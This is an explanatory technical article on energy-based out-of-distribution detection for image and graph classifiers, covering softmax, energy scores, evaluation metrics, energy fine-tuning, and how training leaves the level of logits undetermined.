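# Energy-based out-of-distribution detection and the effect of unbounded scores when they are combined

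## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is an energy score?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a classifier's training data. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. One such score, the energy score, needs no second network or extra training because a short formula computes it from the outputs of any trained classifier. Researchers first used it on images, which a classifier handles one at a time, and later on graphs, where items are linked and a detector can average the scores of linked items.

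A classifier needs a detector because it always picks one of the classes it was trained on and cannot answer "none of these". Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into cats, chickens and dogs, and someone gives it a photograph of a lorry. The network computes one number per class and returns the class with the largest, so it labels the lorry a cat, a chicken or a dog. This design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

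Deployed systems often break that assumption, and their wrong answers often come with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the example of a medical model that confidently diagnoses a difficult case it should have passed to a doctor, so nobody has a reason to check the diagnosis. Similarly, when the pattern of fraud changes, a model trained on last year's payments receives transactions unlike any it was trained on. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* that a detector could hold these back for further checks. But a model that rejects too many inputs can also fail its users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It may be very accurate on the images it accepts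 and still be useless to the hospital that bought the scanner.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) argues against adding a fourth class, "other", and training on examples of it, because the possible OOD inputs are unlimited and no training set can cover them. Some methods do train with a sample of known OOD examples, which is called OOD exposure, but the sample contains only what somebody thought to include. What counts as OOD also depends on the task. Cai and colleagues point out that an input of a known class from a new source is ID if the aim is to catch new classes, and OOD if the aim is to catch new sources. For the animal classifier, a pencil drawing of a cat would be such an input.

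### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The raw numbers that a classifier outputs, one per class, are its logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ over $C$ classes,

$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}}.$$

If a classifier outputs the logits 4, 1 and 1 for cat, chicken and dog, their exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to about 60.03. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax probabilities of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. These probabilities sum to one for every input, even a lorry, which belongs to none of the three classes. A high softmax probability therefore means only that one class has a much larger logit than the other listed classes.

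Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, and for classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, rewrites it directly in logits:

$$\ell(z, y) = -\log p(y \mid z) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c} - z_y.$$

The loss for the photograph with logits (4, 1, 1) is about 4.095 − 4 = 0.095 if it shows a cat, and about 4.095 − 1 = 3.095 if it shows a chicken. The average loss is taken over labelled training examples, which are all ID, so no term in it rewards uncertain predictions for a photograph of a lorry.

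Softmax confidence can even grow as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each one. An input scaled up without limit eventually stays in a single unbounded region. There, the gap between the largest logit and the rest almost always grows in proportion to the scaling, so the top softmax probability approaches one. Pixel values have an upper limit, so real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, but the result still removes any general reason to treat softmax confidence as a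 measure of familiarity.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts $x$ as ID when $S(x) \ge \gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax probability, and it remains the standard baseline. With that score and a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the photograph above, which scores 0.91, and sends a photograph that scores 0.6 to a human.

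Practitioners usually set the threshold by computing scores for held-out ID examples and choosing the value that accepts a fixed share of them, commonly 95%. This requires no OOD data. It fixes the share of ID inputs the detector will wrongly reject, but not the share of OOD inputs it will wrongly accept.

Two measures of detection quality recur in this literature. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID inputs score 6, 5 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 4.5 and 2. The ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 4 against 4.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because, when one kind of input is rare, a detector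 can reach high accuracy by always predicting the common kind.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If the threshold that accepts 95 of 100 ID photographs also accepts 30 of 100 OOD photographs of lorries, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. Cai and colleagues note that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. Both measures are called FPR95, but their values are not comparable.

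A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95, because FPR95 is especially sensitive to the lowest ID scores. Suppose 94 of 100 ID inputs score 10, the other 6 score 0, and every OOD input scores 5. An ID input outscores an OOD input 94% of the time, so AUROC is 94%. But because of the 6 low scores, accepting 95 of the ID inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0, which also accepts every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%.

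### Energy and its sign

The word "energy" comes from physics by way of energy-based models, a family of models that map each input to a single number, low for data like those observed and high for the rest. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed how to read such a number off an ordinary classifier. An energy-based model turns energies into class probabilities by

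$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\sum_{c} e^{-E(x,c)}}.$$

Set the energy of an input paired with a class to minus that class's logit, $E(x,y) = -z_y$, and this formula becomes the softmax. The denominator then supplies an energy for the input as a whole, whatever its class:

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}.$$

Liu and colleagues also include a temperature $T$, which divides the logits inside the exponential and multiplies the logarithm. Here, $T = 1$.

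The sum inside the logarithm is the softmax denominator computed above. For logits (4, 1, 1), the sum is about 60.03 and its logarithm is about 4.10, so the energy is about −4.10 and the negative energy score, $-E(z)$, is about 4.10. A second photograph with logits (1, 0.5, 0) has a negative energy score of about 1.68, so a detector with a threshold of 3 would accept the first photograph and reject the second.

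The log-sum-exp function is a smoothed maximum. Its value lies between the largest logit and $\log C$ above it, which for three classes and a largest logit of 4 means between 4 and about 5.10. The negative energy score thus follows the height of the largest logit, whereas the softmax probability depends on its lead over the others. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. In the example, −4.095 + 4 = −0.095, and the exponential of −0.095 is again 0.91. Energy therefore retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax confidence discards. Liu and colleagues expect this level to be informative because training tends to raise the true class's logit on ID inputs, though adding a constant to every logit (a logit shift) would change the energy without changing the probabilities or the loss.

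From here on, "energy" means $E$, which is higher for less familiar inputs. Detection uses the negative energy score $-E$, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

Papers disagree on the sign of the energy score, so readers have to check it in each one. *TriScore* (2026) calls the version with the minus sign in front the "standard raw energy score". In *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), "Energy score" is the positive log-sum-exp, so a high value marks an ID input. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, put their threshold on $E$ itself and accept low values. The most confusing case is *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, in which Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) define $E$ with the minus sign and detect with $-E$, but describe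 the outliers among OOD nodes as having "extremely high energy scores". That makes sense only if "energy" there means negative energy, since OOD nodes should have high energy.

Changing the sign of the score does not affect detection quality as long as the direction of the threshold changes too. But reading the score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

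A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation graph each node is a paper and each edge a citation. The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it, and its degree is the number of its neighbours. The adjacency matrix $A$ records all this in a square table, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. For three nodes in a chain, 1–2–3,

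$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the degrees are 1, 2 and 1. Let $D$ be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of node values by $D^{-1}A$ replaces each value by the mean of its neighbours' values. If the three nodes carry the values 1, 2 and 6, the middle node gets (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 and each end node gets 2.

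In node classification every node has a vector of features, such as the words that occur in a paper, and some nodes have a known label, such as the paper's field. The task is to predict the missing labels. A graph neural network does this in layers, and each layer updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Wu and colleagues build their detector on the graph convolutional network (GCN). One of its layers gives node $i$ the new vector

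$$h_i' = \sigma\Big( W \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} \Big).$$

Here $h_j$ is node $j$'s vector from the previous layer, or its raw features in the first layer, and $N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours. The sum includes node $i$ itself, so that the node keeps part of its own vector, and $d_i$ is the node's degree plus one. The sum is weighted so that neighbours with many edges contribute less. The layer multiplies the sum by a matrix of learned weights $W$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, such as the ReLU. The last layer's output is the node's logits, and softmax, cross-entropy and energy apply to them as before. With two layers, a node's logits depend on its neighbours and on its neighbours' neighbours.

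An image classifier gives identical photographs identical logits, whatever else is in the test set. A graph neural network also uses the citations between papers, so two papers with the same words but different citations will generally get different logits, and changing one paper's text can change the energy of every paper it is close enough to influence in the citation graph. The papers are also dependent before any network is applied, because authors cite work related to their own, so a citation is evidence about both papers it connects. Yang and colleagues distinguish between whole graphs and nodes in this respect. Molecules in a collection, each one a graph of atoms, can still count as independent examples, as photographs do, but the nodes inside one graph cannot.

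An OOD node is therefore rarely isolated. It may be in the same graph as the training nodes, and in some set-ups its features and edges are already present during training and only its status is unknown. Cai and colleagues observe that an OOD node can have mostly ID neighbours, in which case mixing may hide what is unusual about it, and that mixing can also make an ID node look unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so they average the energies themselves along the edges after classification, a step known as propagation. This assumption fails at cross edges, which join an ID node to an OOD node.

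## How well do energy scores work when each input is judged alone?

Liu and colleagues designed the energy score for images that a detector judges one at a time, and most of the evidence about it comes from that setting. The score clearly beat softmax confidence in their experiments, but its advantage is smaller on later benchmarks, and softmax confidence does better on some networks. Training with known OOD examples usually improves detection much more than switching between the two scores.

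### Why energy might beat softmax confidence

Liu and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to show that cross-entropy training tends to raise the negative energy scores of training images. A training step raises the true class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the true class. It lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the photograph with logits (4, 1, 1) shows a cat. A step of size one, taken directly on the logits, changes them to about (4.09, 0.95, 0.95) and raises the negative energy score from about 4.095 to about 4.174.

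A step can also lower the negative energy score. If the same photograph shows a chicken, the step reduces the large cat logit, giving logits of about (3.09, 1.95, 0.95), and the score falls to about 3.45. But by the end of training, a network usually classifies most of its training images correctly, and for those images a step taken directly on the logits never lowers the score. Real training steps change weights that all images share, so the score tends not to fall but still can. The method also depends on scores rising less for OOD images, which are not used in ordinary training.

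Softmax confidence hides much of this rise. Its logarithm equals the largest logit plus the energy, and on a familiar image the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two largely cancel. Liu and colleagues conclude that softmax confidence is a biased score for OOD detection. They also treat energy as a stand-in for the input's probability density, which requires further assumptions.

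"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" illustrates the cancellation with two images. One came from CIFAR-10, the network's training set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their softmax confidences were 1.00 and 0.99, respectively, but their negative energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. A softmax threshold would have to fall between 0.99 and 1.00 to separate the images, whereas an energy threshold of 9 separates them easily.

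The difference comes almost entirely from the largest logit. The logarithm of 0.99 is about −0.01, so by the same sum the largest logit was about 7.10 for the house-number image and about 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image. When confidence is close to one, the negative energy score is almost exactly the largest logit, so the largest logit alone would have separated this pair just as well.

### The original experiments

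Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, and compared the two scores on the same network, so classification accuracy could not differ. They used six OOD test sets: Textures, SVHN, Places365, two versions of the LSUN scene dataset (cropped and resized) and iSUN. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, switching to energy cut the mean FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the mean fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still accepted nearly three quarters of the OOD images.

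The gain on CIFAR-10 looks much smaller in AUROC, which rose from 90.90% to 91.88% on average. AUROC fell on two of the six OOD sets, from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN, though FPR95 improved on both. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD set, AUROC improved but FPR95 worsened slightly, from 84.59% to 85.82%.

One of the six test sets, the resized LSUN images, has a known flaw. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, left it out because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. This flaw does not explain the original result, because the mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 still falls from about 50.8% to 34.1% without that set.

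The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's feature space (the vectors computed just before the logits). It did better than energy on Textures, accepting 15.00% of OOD images compared with energy's 52.79%, but worse on Places365, accepting 68.57% compared with 40.14%. Liu and colleagues stress that energy needs no tuning, whereas the Mahalanobis method has settings to choose, sometimes with the help of additional data. Energy's temperature can stay at 1, since higher values made detection worse.

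Energy also did well on text. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that sorts requests to a dialogue system into 150 known intents. They used the F1 score to measure how well it caught requests outside those intents. F1 combines the share of such requests caught with the share of rejections that were right. Energy raised the F1 score from 44.86% to 69.64%.

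### Where the plain energy score stands now

Zhang and colleagues split OOD images into near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD images show other kinds of objects, and far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they grouped the OOD sets by how hard their images were to detect. All the networks below are ResNets, a common convolutional design. The values are AUROC in per cent.

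| Training data | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.73 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 77.76 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 90.13 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy does better on far-OOD images in all four rows, but its half-point lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs. On near-OOD images, it does slightly worse in three rows. The largest logit alone always scores within 0.6 points of energy, as the pair of images suggested. On ImageNet-1K far-OOD images, both are well below the best method, ASH, which reaches 95.74% by pruning the network's internal activations before computing the score.

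Near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, are hard to detect with most scores that use only a trained classifier. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that such methods often stop improving on these images. A classifier trained on cats, chickens and dogs will probably give a fox a large dog logit, because a fox has many of the features that the network uses to recognise dogs. The fox's energy will then be low, like a real dog's.

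Some later FPR95 results seem to contradict the original ones. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean FPR95 of 48.24% for energy and 37.21% for softmax on OpenOOD's test sets for CIFAR-10, although the AUROCs are almost equal. The definition of FPR95 may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues use the reversed FPR95, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images. Their AUROCs exactly match those of Wu, Ye and colleagues, which suggests that both papers define FPR95 this way. Under this definition, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring OOD images. If slightly more than 5% of OOD images have very large logits, the detector must reject many ID images to reach the 95% target. The networks and test sets also differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the definition may not account for the whole reversal.

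The type of network can matter more than the choice of score. In October 2026, *TriScore* compared 15 existing methods on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, averaging AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Energy had a higher average AUROC than softmax on the two convolutional networks (82.68% vs. 80.63% on ResNet-50 and 92.09% vs. 87.13% on RegNet), but a lower one on the two transformers (70.70% vs. 79.78% on ViT-B/16 and 77.27% vs. 81.53% on Swin-T). One possible cause of the lower results on transformers is that some classes get larger logits than others whatever the image, and energy mixes this difference with evidence about the image itself. The comparison does not test this explanation.

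*TriScore* also tested how well each method detects ID photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier err. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, energy's AUROC was not far above chance on three of the networks (54.60% to 59.57%) and reached 70.29% on RegNet. Softmax was slightly better than energy on ResNet-50 and Swin-T, and worse on the other two.

Energy scores remain weaker on textures than methods that use feature space. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Wu, Ye and colleagues, the distance to the nearest training images in feature space reached an AUROC of 93.16% on Textures, against 89.47% for energy. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 83.66% and 78.35%. *GOOD* (2025) found a similar pattern on a hundred ImageNet classes. Feature distance separated textures better, while energy did better on plants and animals from iNaturalist and on two sets of scenes.

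Another kind of shift changes how a known class looks. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1K by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC because they tended to reject these unfamiliar-looking images.

The plain energy score can fail on specialised data even when the OOD images look nothing like the training images. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise four diseases and healthy tissue on apple leaves. On photographs of cars, energy had an AUROC of 51.6%, barely better than guessing, and softmax had 48.2%. On flowers, the two scores reached only 40.4% and 41.5%, so a flower usually scored as more in-distribution than an apple leaf.

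### Training with known OOD examples

Liu and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning a trained classifier with a loss on the energy itself, an approach that researchers later carried over to graphs. It requires OOD exposure, for which they used images from a large web collection after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. The training objective is the usual cross-entropy plus a small multiple (0.1) of

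$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big].$$

Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows with the square of the distance on the other. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. An ID image with energy −20 is 3 above its margin, so it adds a penalty of 9, and training lowers its energy. An OOD image with energy −8 is 3 below its margin, so it also adds 9, but training raises its energy.

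Fine-tuning for ten epochs (passes through the ID training data) cut the mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.01% to 3.32%, with classification error still about 5%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 73.60% to 47.55%, and classification error rose by about half a percentage point. The closest comparison is Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the network to give every class equal probability on the same OOD images. Its FPR95 was 8.53% on CIFAR-10 and 58.10% on CIFAR-100. These results come from fine-tuning each network once with one random seed, so they do not show how much the gains vary between runs.

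In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure helped mainly when the test images resembled the OOD images used in training. On ImageNet-200, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%.

Energy fine-tuning greatly improved the apple-leaf detector. Shah used 1,600 general photographs as OOD examples and set the margins at the median energies of held-out ID and OOD images. AUROC rose to 93.8% on cars, 94.2% on textures and 95.2% on flowers, while classification accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah ranks this method first among those compared, but the ranking does not include a simpler network with a sixth class for OOD images. That network was trained on the same 1,600 photographs and scored at least 99.9% on all three sets. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it had labelled OOD data, but energy fine-tuning used the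 same data. Most of the improvement may therefore come from training on OOD examples rather than from using energy.

The two hinges set only an upper limit for ID energies and a lower limit for OOD energies. An ID image adds no penalty once its energy is below −23, whether it is −24 or −300. Similarly, an OOD image adds no penalty at −4 or at +300.

A simpler loss drops both fixed margins and requires only that OOD energies exceed ID energies by some amount. Liu and colleagues tried this and found that the gap between the two groups could stabilise while the energies kept changing, so they preferred two hinge terms. Wu, Zeng and colleagues trained their dialogue classifier with the simpler loss and 100 labelled OOD requests, which raised its F1 score from 69.64% to 74.06%. Training made the scores in each group less spread out, but it also lowered the negative energy scores of both ID and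 OOD requests.

If all energies shift by the same amount, a detector that judges each input alone works just as well, as long as somebody resets the threshold. Wu, Ye and colleagues compared a loss with two hinges, which sets targets for the energies, with a loss on the energy difference alone, which does not. They used rotated, blurred and otherwise altered training images in place of real OOD examples. On CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC was 96.22% with the two hinges and 96.30% with the difference loss. On CIFAR-100, the difference loss did better, with 88.03% against 83.32%.

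## Why does training leave the level and range of the energy score undetermined?

Each input's energy can shift by a different amount without changing the cross-entropy loss. These shifts can change the order of the scores, whereas a uniform shift only requires a new threshold. Cross-entropy also sets no upper limit on the size of the logits. The level and range of the energy score therefore depend on the initial weights, the optimiser and the architecture as well as on the loss. This matters most when a detector averages scores instead of classifying each input separately.

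### Shift and scale

Take the photograph with logits (4, 1, 1) again and add 5 to each logit, which gives (9, 6, 6). Every exponential in the softmax grows by a factor of $e^5$, and so does their sum, so the probabilities stay at about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss stays at 0.095. The negative energy score, however, rises by exactly 5, from 4.095 to 9.095. For any constant $s$,

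$$-E(z + s\mathbf{1}) = -E(z) + s,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

The constant can differ between inputs. A network could add 5 to all the logits for every dog photograph and subtract 50 from all the logits for one cat photograph without changing its accuracy, confidence or loss. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, points out that monitoring only the cross-entropy cannot reveal such a drift.

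Scaling the logits does change the probabilities. Tripling (4, 1, 1) gives (12, 3, 3) and a negative energy score of about 12.00. The probability of "cat" rises from 0.91 to 0.99975. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss falls from 0.095 to 0.00025. If it shows a chicken, the loss rises from 3.095 to 9.000.

Mistakes on the training set therefore hold the logits back. Suppose there are none, so that the true class has the largest logit on every training example (the data are then called separable). The loss on one example depends only on the gaps between the true class's logit and the others:

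$$\ell(z, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_c)}\Big).$$

All of these gaps are positive, so multiplying the logits by any number above one widens them and lowers the loss on every example. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite logit size is best. The final layer can always lower the loss further by enlarging its weights.

In practice, the logits stop growing because training ends after a set number of epochs and because most recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By then the loss has almost no influence. Increasing the logits from (12, 3, 3) to (120, 30, 30) would lower the loss by less than 0.0003 but raise the negative energy score from 12 to 120.

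Larger logits also spread the scores out. The second photograph, with logits (1, 0.5, 0), has a score of 1.68, 2.4 below the first photograph's. Tripling the logits raises the two scores to 3.24 and 12.00 and widens the gap to 8.8.

In a graph convolutional network, the size of the logits also depends on a node's position. The layer formula given earlier divides each neighbour's vector by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ before adding them up, and these weights do not generally sum to one. If all nodes have the same vector $h$, a node with $d_i = 4$ whose neighbours also have $d_j = 4$ gets a sum of exactly $h$. A hub with 99 such neighbours gets $99h/\sqrt{100 \cdot 4} + h/100$, or about $4.96h$. If this is the last layer, it has no biases, and the first node's logits are (4, 1, 1), then the hub's logits are about (19.8, 5.0, 5.0). The hub's score is 19.8 and the first node's is 4.1, although their features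 are the same.

### Splitting the score into two parts

A short derivation separates the part of the score that cross-entropy ignores from the part that it affects. Write $\bar z$ for the mean of an input's logits. Kim gives the first step: the log-sum-exp equals $\bar z$ plus the log-sum-exp of the logits after subtracting $\bar z$ from each. The second step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. From the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of $C$ classes probability $1/C$, to the softmax output $p$, it is

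$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C} \log \frac{1/C}{p_c} = -\log C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c.$$

Since $\log p_c = z_c + E(z)$, the average of $\log p_c$ over the classes is $\bar z + E(z)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$-E(z) = \bar z + \log C + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p).$$

The same three sets of logits show how this works, up to rounding:

| Logits | Mean logit | log 3 | KL from uniform | Negative energy score |
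|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.099 | 0.996 | 4.095 |
| (9, 6, 6) | 7 | 1.099 | 0.996 | 9.095 |
| (12, 3, 3) | 6 | 1.099 | 4.902 | 12.000 |

Adding 5 changes only the mean logit. Tripling changes both the mean logit and the KL term.

The mean logit can be any number, positive or negative, and does not affect the loss. The KL term is zero when the classes are equally likely and positive otherwise, and it grows without bound as any class's probability approaches zero. A very high score can therefore come from either term, but a node with a negative energy score below $\log C$ must have a negative mean logit. With seven classes, $\log C$ is about 1.95.

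If every input had the same mean logit, the energy score would depend only on the softmax output. It would still differ from softmax confidence, because the KL term depends on all the probabilities and is especially sensitive to the smallest. For example, the outputs (0.91, 0.045, 0.045) and (0.91, 0.089, 0.001) have the same confidence, but their KL terms are 1.00 and 2.04. The second input would get the higher energy score only because one class has a probability near zero.

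This complicates the usual explanation that energy does better than softmax confidence because it keeps the level of the logits. Both of the images that Liu and colleagues used as illustrations could have had a mean logit of zero. With ten classes, a mean of zero and nine equal lower logits, the CIFAR-10 image's score of 11.19 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.99996, which rounds to the reported 1.00. The house number's score of 7.11 and confidence of 0.99 are also possible with a mean of zero, if one of the nine lower logits is somewhat larger than the rest. So the scores and confidences alone do not show whether the difference came from the level of the logits or from tiny probabilities lost in rounding.

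### What gradient descent does to the mean logit

The loss does not depend on the mean logit, but the mean logit might still drift during training. A precise result about the final layer holds for plain gradient descent.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the $y_c$ sum to one, so the gradient sums to zero over the classes, and a gradient step taken directly on the logits does not change their mean. For the cat photograph, the gradient is about (−0.091, 0.045, 0.045), and the step shown earlier raised the negative energy score entirely through the KL term. Liu and colleagues' gradient argument can therefore explain why training images would have more extreme softmax outputs, but not why they would have a higher mean logit.

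The same cancellation applies to the final layer's weights. This layer computes each logit as $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the input's feature vector, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weight vector and bias of class $c$. The gradient for $w_c$ is $(p_c - y_c)h$, which sums to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the individual weight vectors but not their sum, and the same is true of the biases. This also holds for the last layer of a graph convolutional network, where the weighted sum of neighbouring vectors replaces $h$.

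Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from a symmetry. Adding the same vector to every class's weights does not change the loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction and gradient descent never moves along it. With weight decay, the sum of the classes' weight vectors shrinks exponentially towards zero, at a rate that does not depend on the data. In their experiments with VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on small ImageNet pictures, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 would reduce the sum to about 14% of its initial value after 40,000 steps.

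*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that without weight decay, the mean weight vector stays fixed with or without momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Kunin and colleagues saw the sum of the weight vectors oscillate on its way to zero when they used weight decay and very strong momentum.

A fixed sum of weights does not mean a fixed mean logit. Averaging $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$ over the classes gives

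$$\bar z = \bar w \cdot h + \bar b,$$

where $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ are the mean weight vector and the mean bias. The earlier layers keep changing $h$, so the mean logit can change even while $\bar w$ stays put. If $\bar w$ is (0.1, 0) and $\bar b$ is zero, an input with $h$ = (2, 5) has a mean logit of 0.2. If training moves that input's features to (20, 5), its mean logit becomes 2.

Still, $\bar w$ usually starts small. When the initial weight vectors are independent, random and centred on zero, their mean is typically about $1/\sqrt{C}$ times as long as one of them, or roughly a third for ten classes. Under plain gradient descent, the mean then stays at that length or shrinks, while the differences between classes grow as the network learns. The logit shift in such a network should therefore be modest compared with the spread of the logits.

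Adam, an optimiser used to train most language models and many graph networks, removes the guarantee. It divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients still take sizeable steps. On the first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the first training example is a cat, the cat bias goes up by the learning rate and the chicken and dog biases each go down by the same amount. The sum of the biases therefore falls, even though the gradients sum to zero.

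### How large is logit shift in practice?

The clearest measurements come from language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the possible next words or word pieces. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with ordinary Adam and compared the length of the mean output vector, the equivalent of $\bar w$, with the average length of the individual vectors. The ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82. For about 50,000 independent random vectors it would be around 0.004, so most of this common component must have built up in training. The ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 when they trained the same models with a modified Adam that restores the cancellation by using one shared step size for all output vectors.

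That is strong evidence that Adam can produce a large common component, but a classifier with ten classes may behave differently. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the drift to differences in word frequency. Some words are thousands of times as common as others, so Adam takes very different step sizes for them. With ten equally common classes, the step sizes should be much closer and the drift smaller. The language models also used the same vectors to represent input words and to predict words, which image classifiers and graph networks do not.

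A large $\bar w$ produces a large mean logit only if the feature vectors point partly along it. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) found this alignment in training runs where the logits tend to diverge. To prevent the divergence, they subtracted the mean output vector from every output vector after each training step, which sets the mean logit to zero and changes nothing else in exact arithmetic. This made the largest logits in those runs considerably smaller, so the mean logit must have accounted for a good part of their size.

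Centring also made training more stable. Averaged over seven learning rates, the test loss of unmodified models was 0.31 to 0.51 above its best value, depending on the model's size, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 with centring and 0.10 to 0.38 with weight decay alone. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay would eventually eliminate the common component, but these models were trained with Adam, which kept adding to that component.

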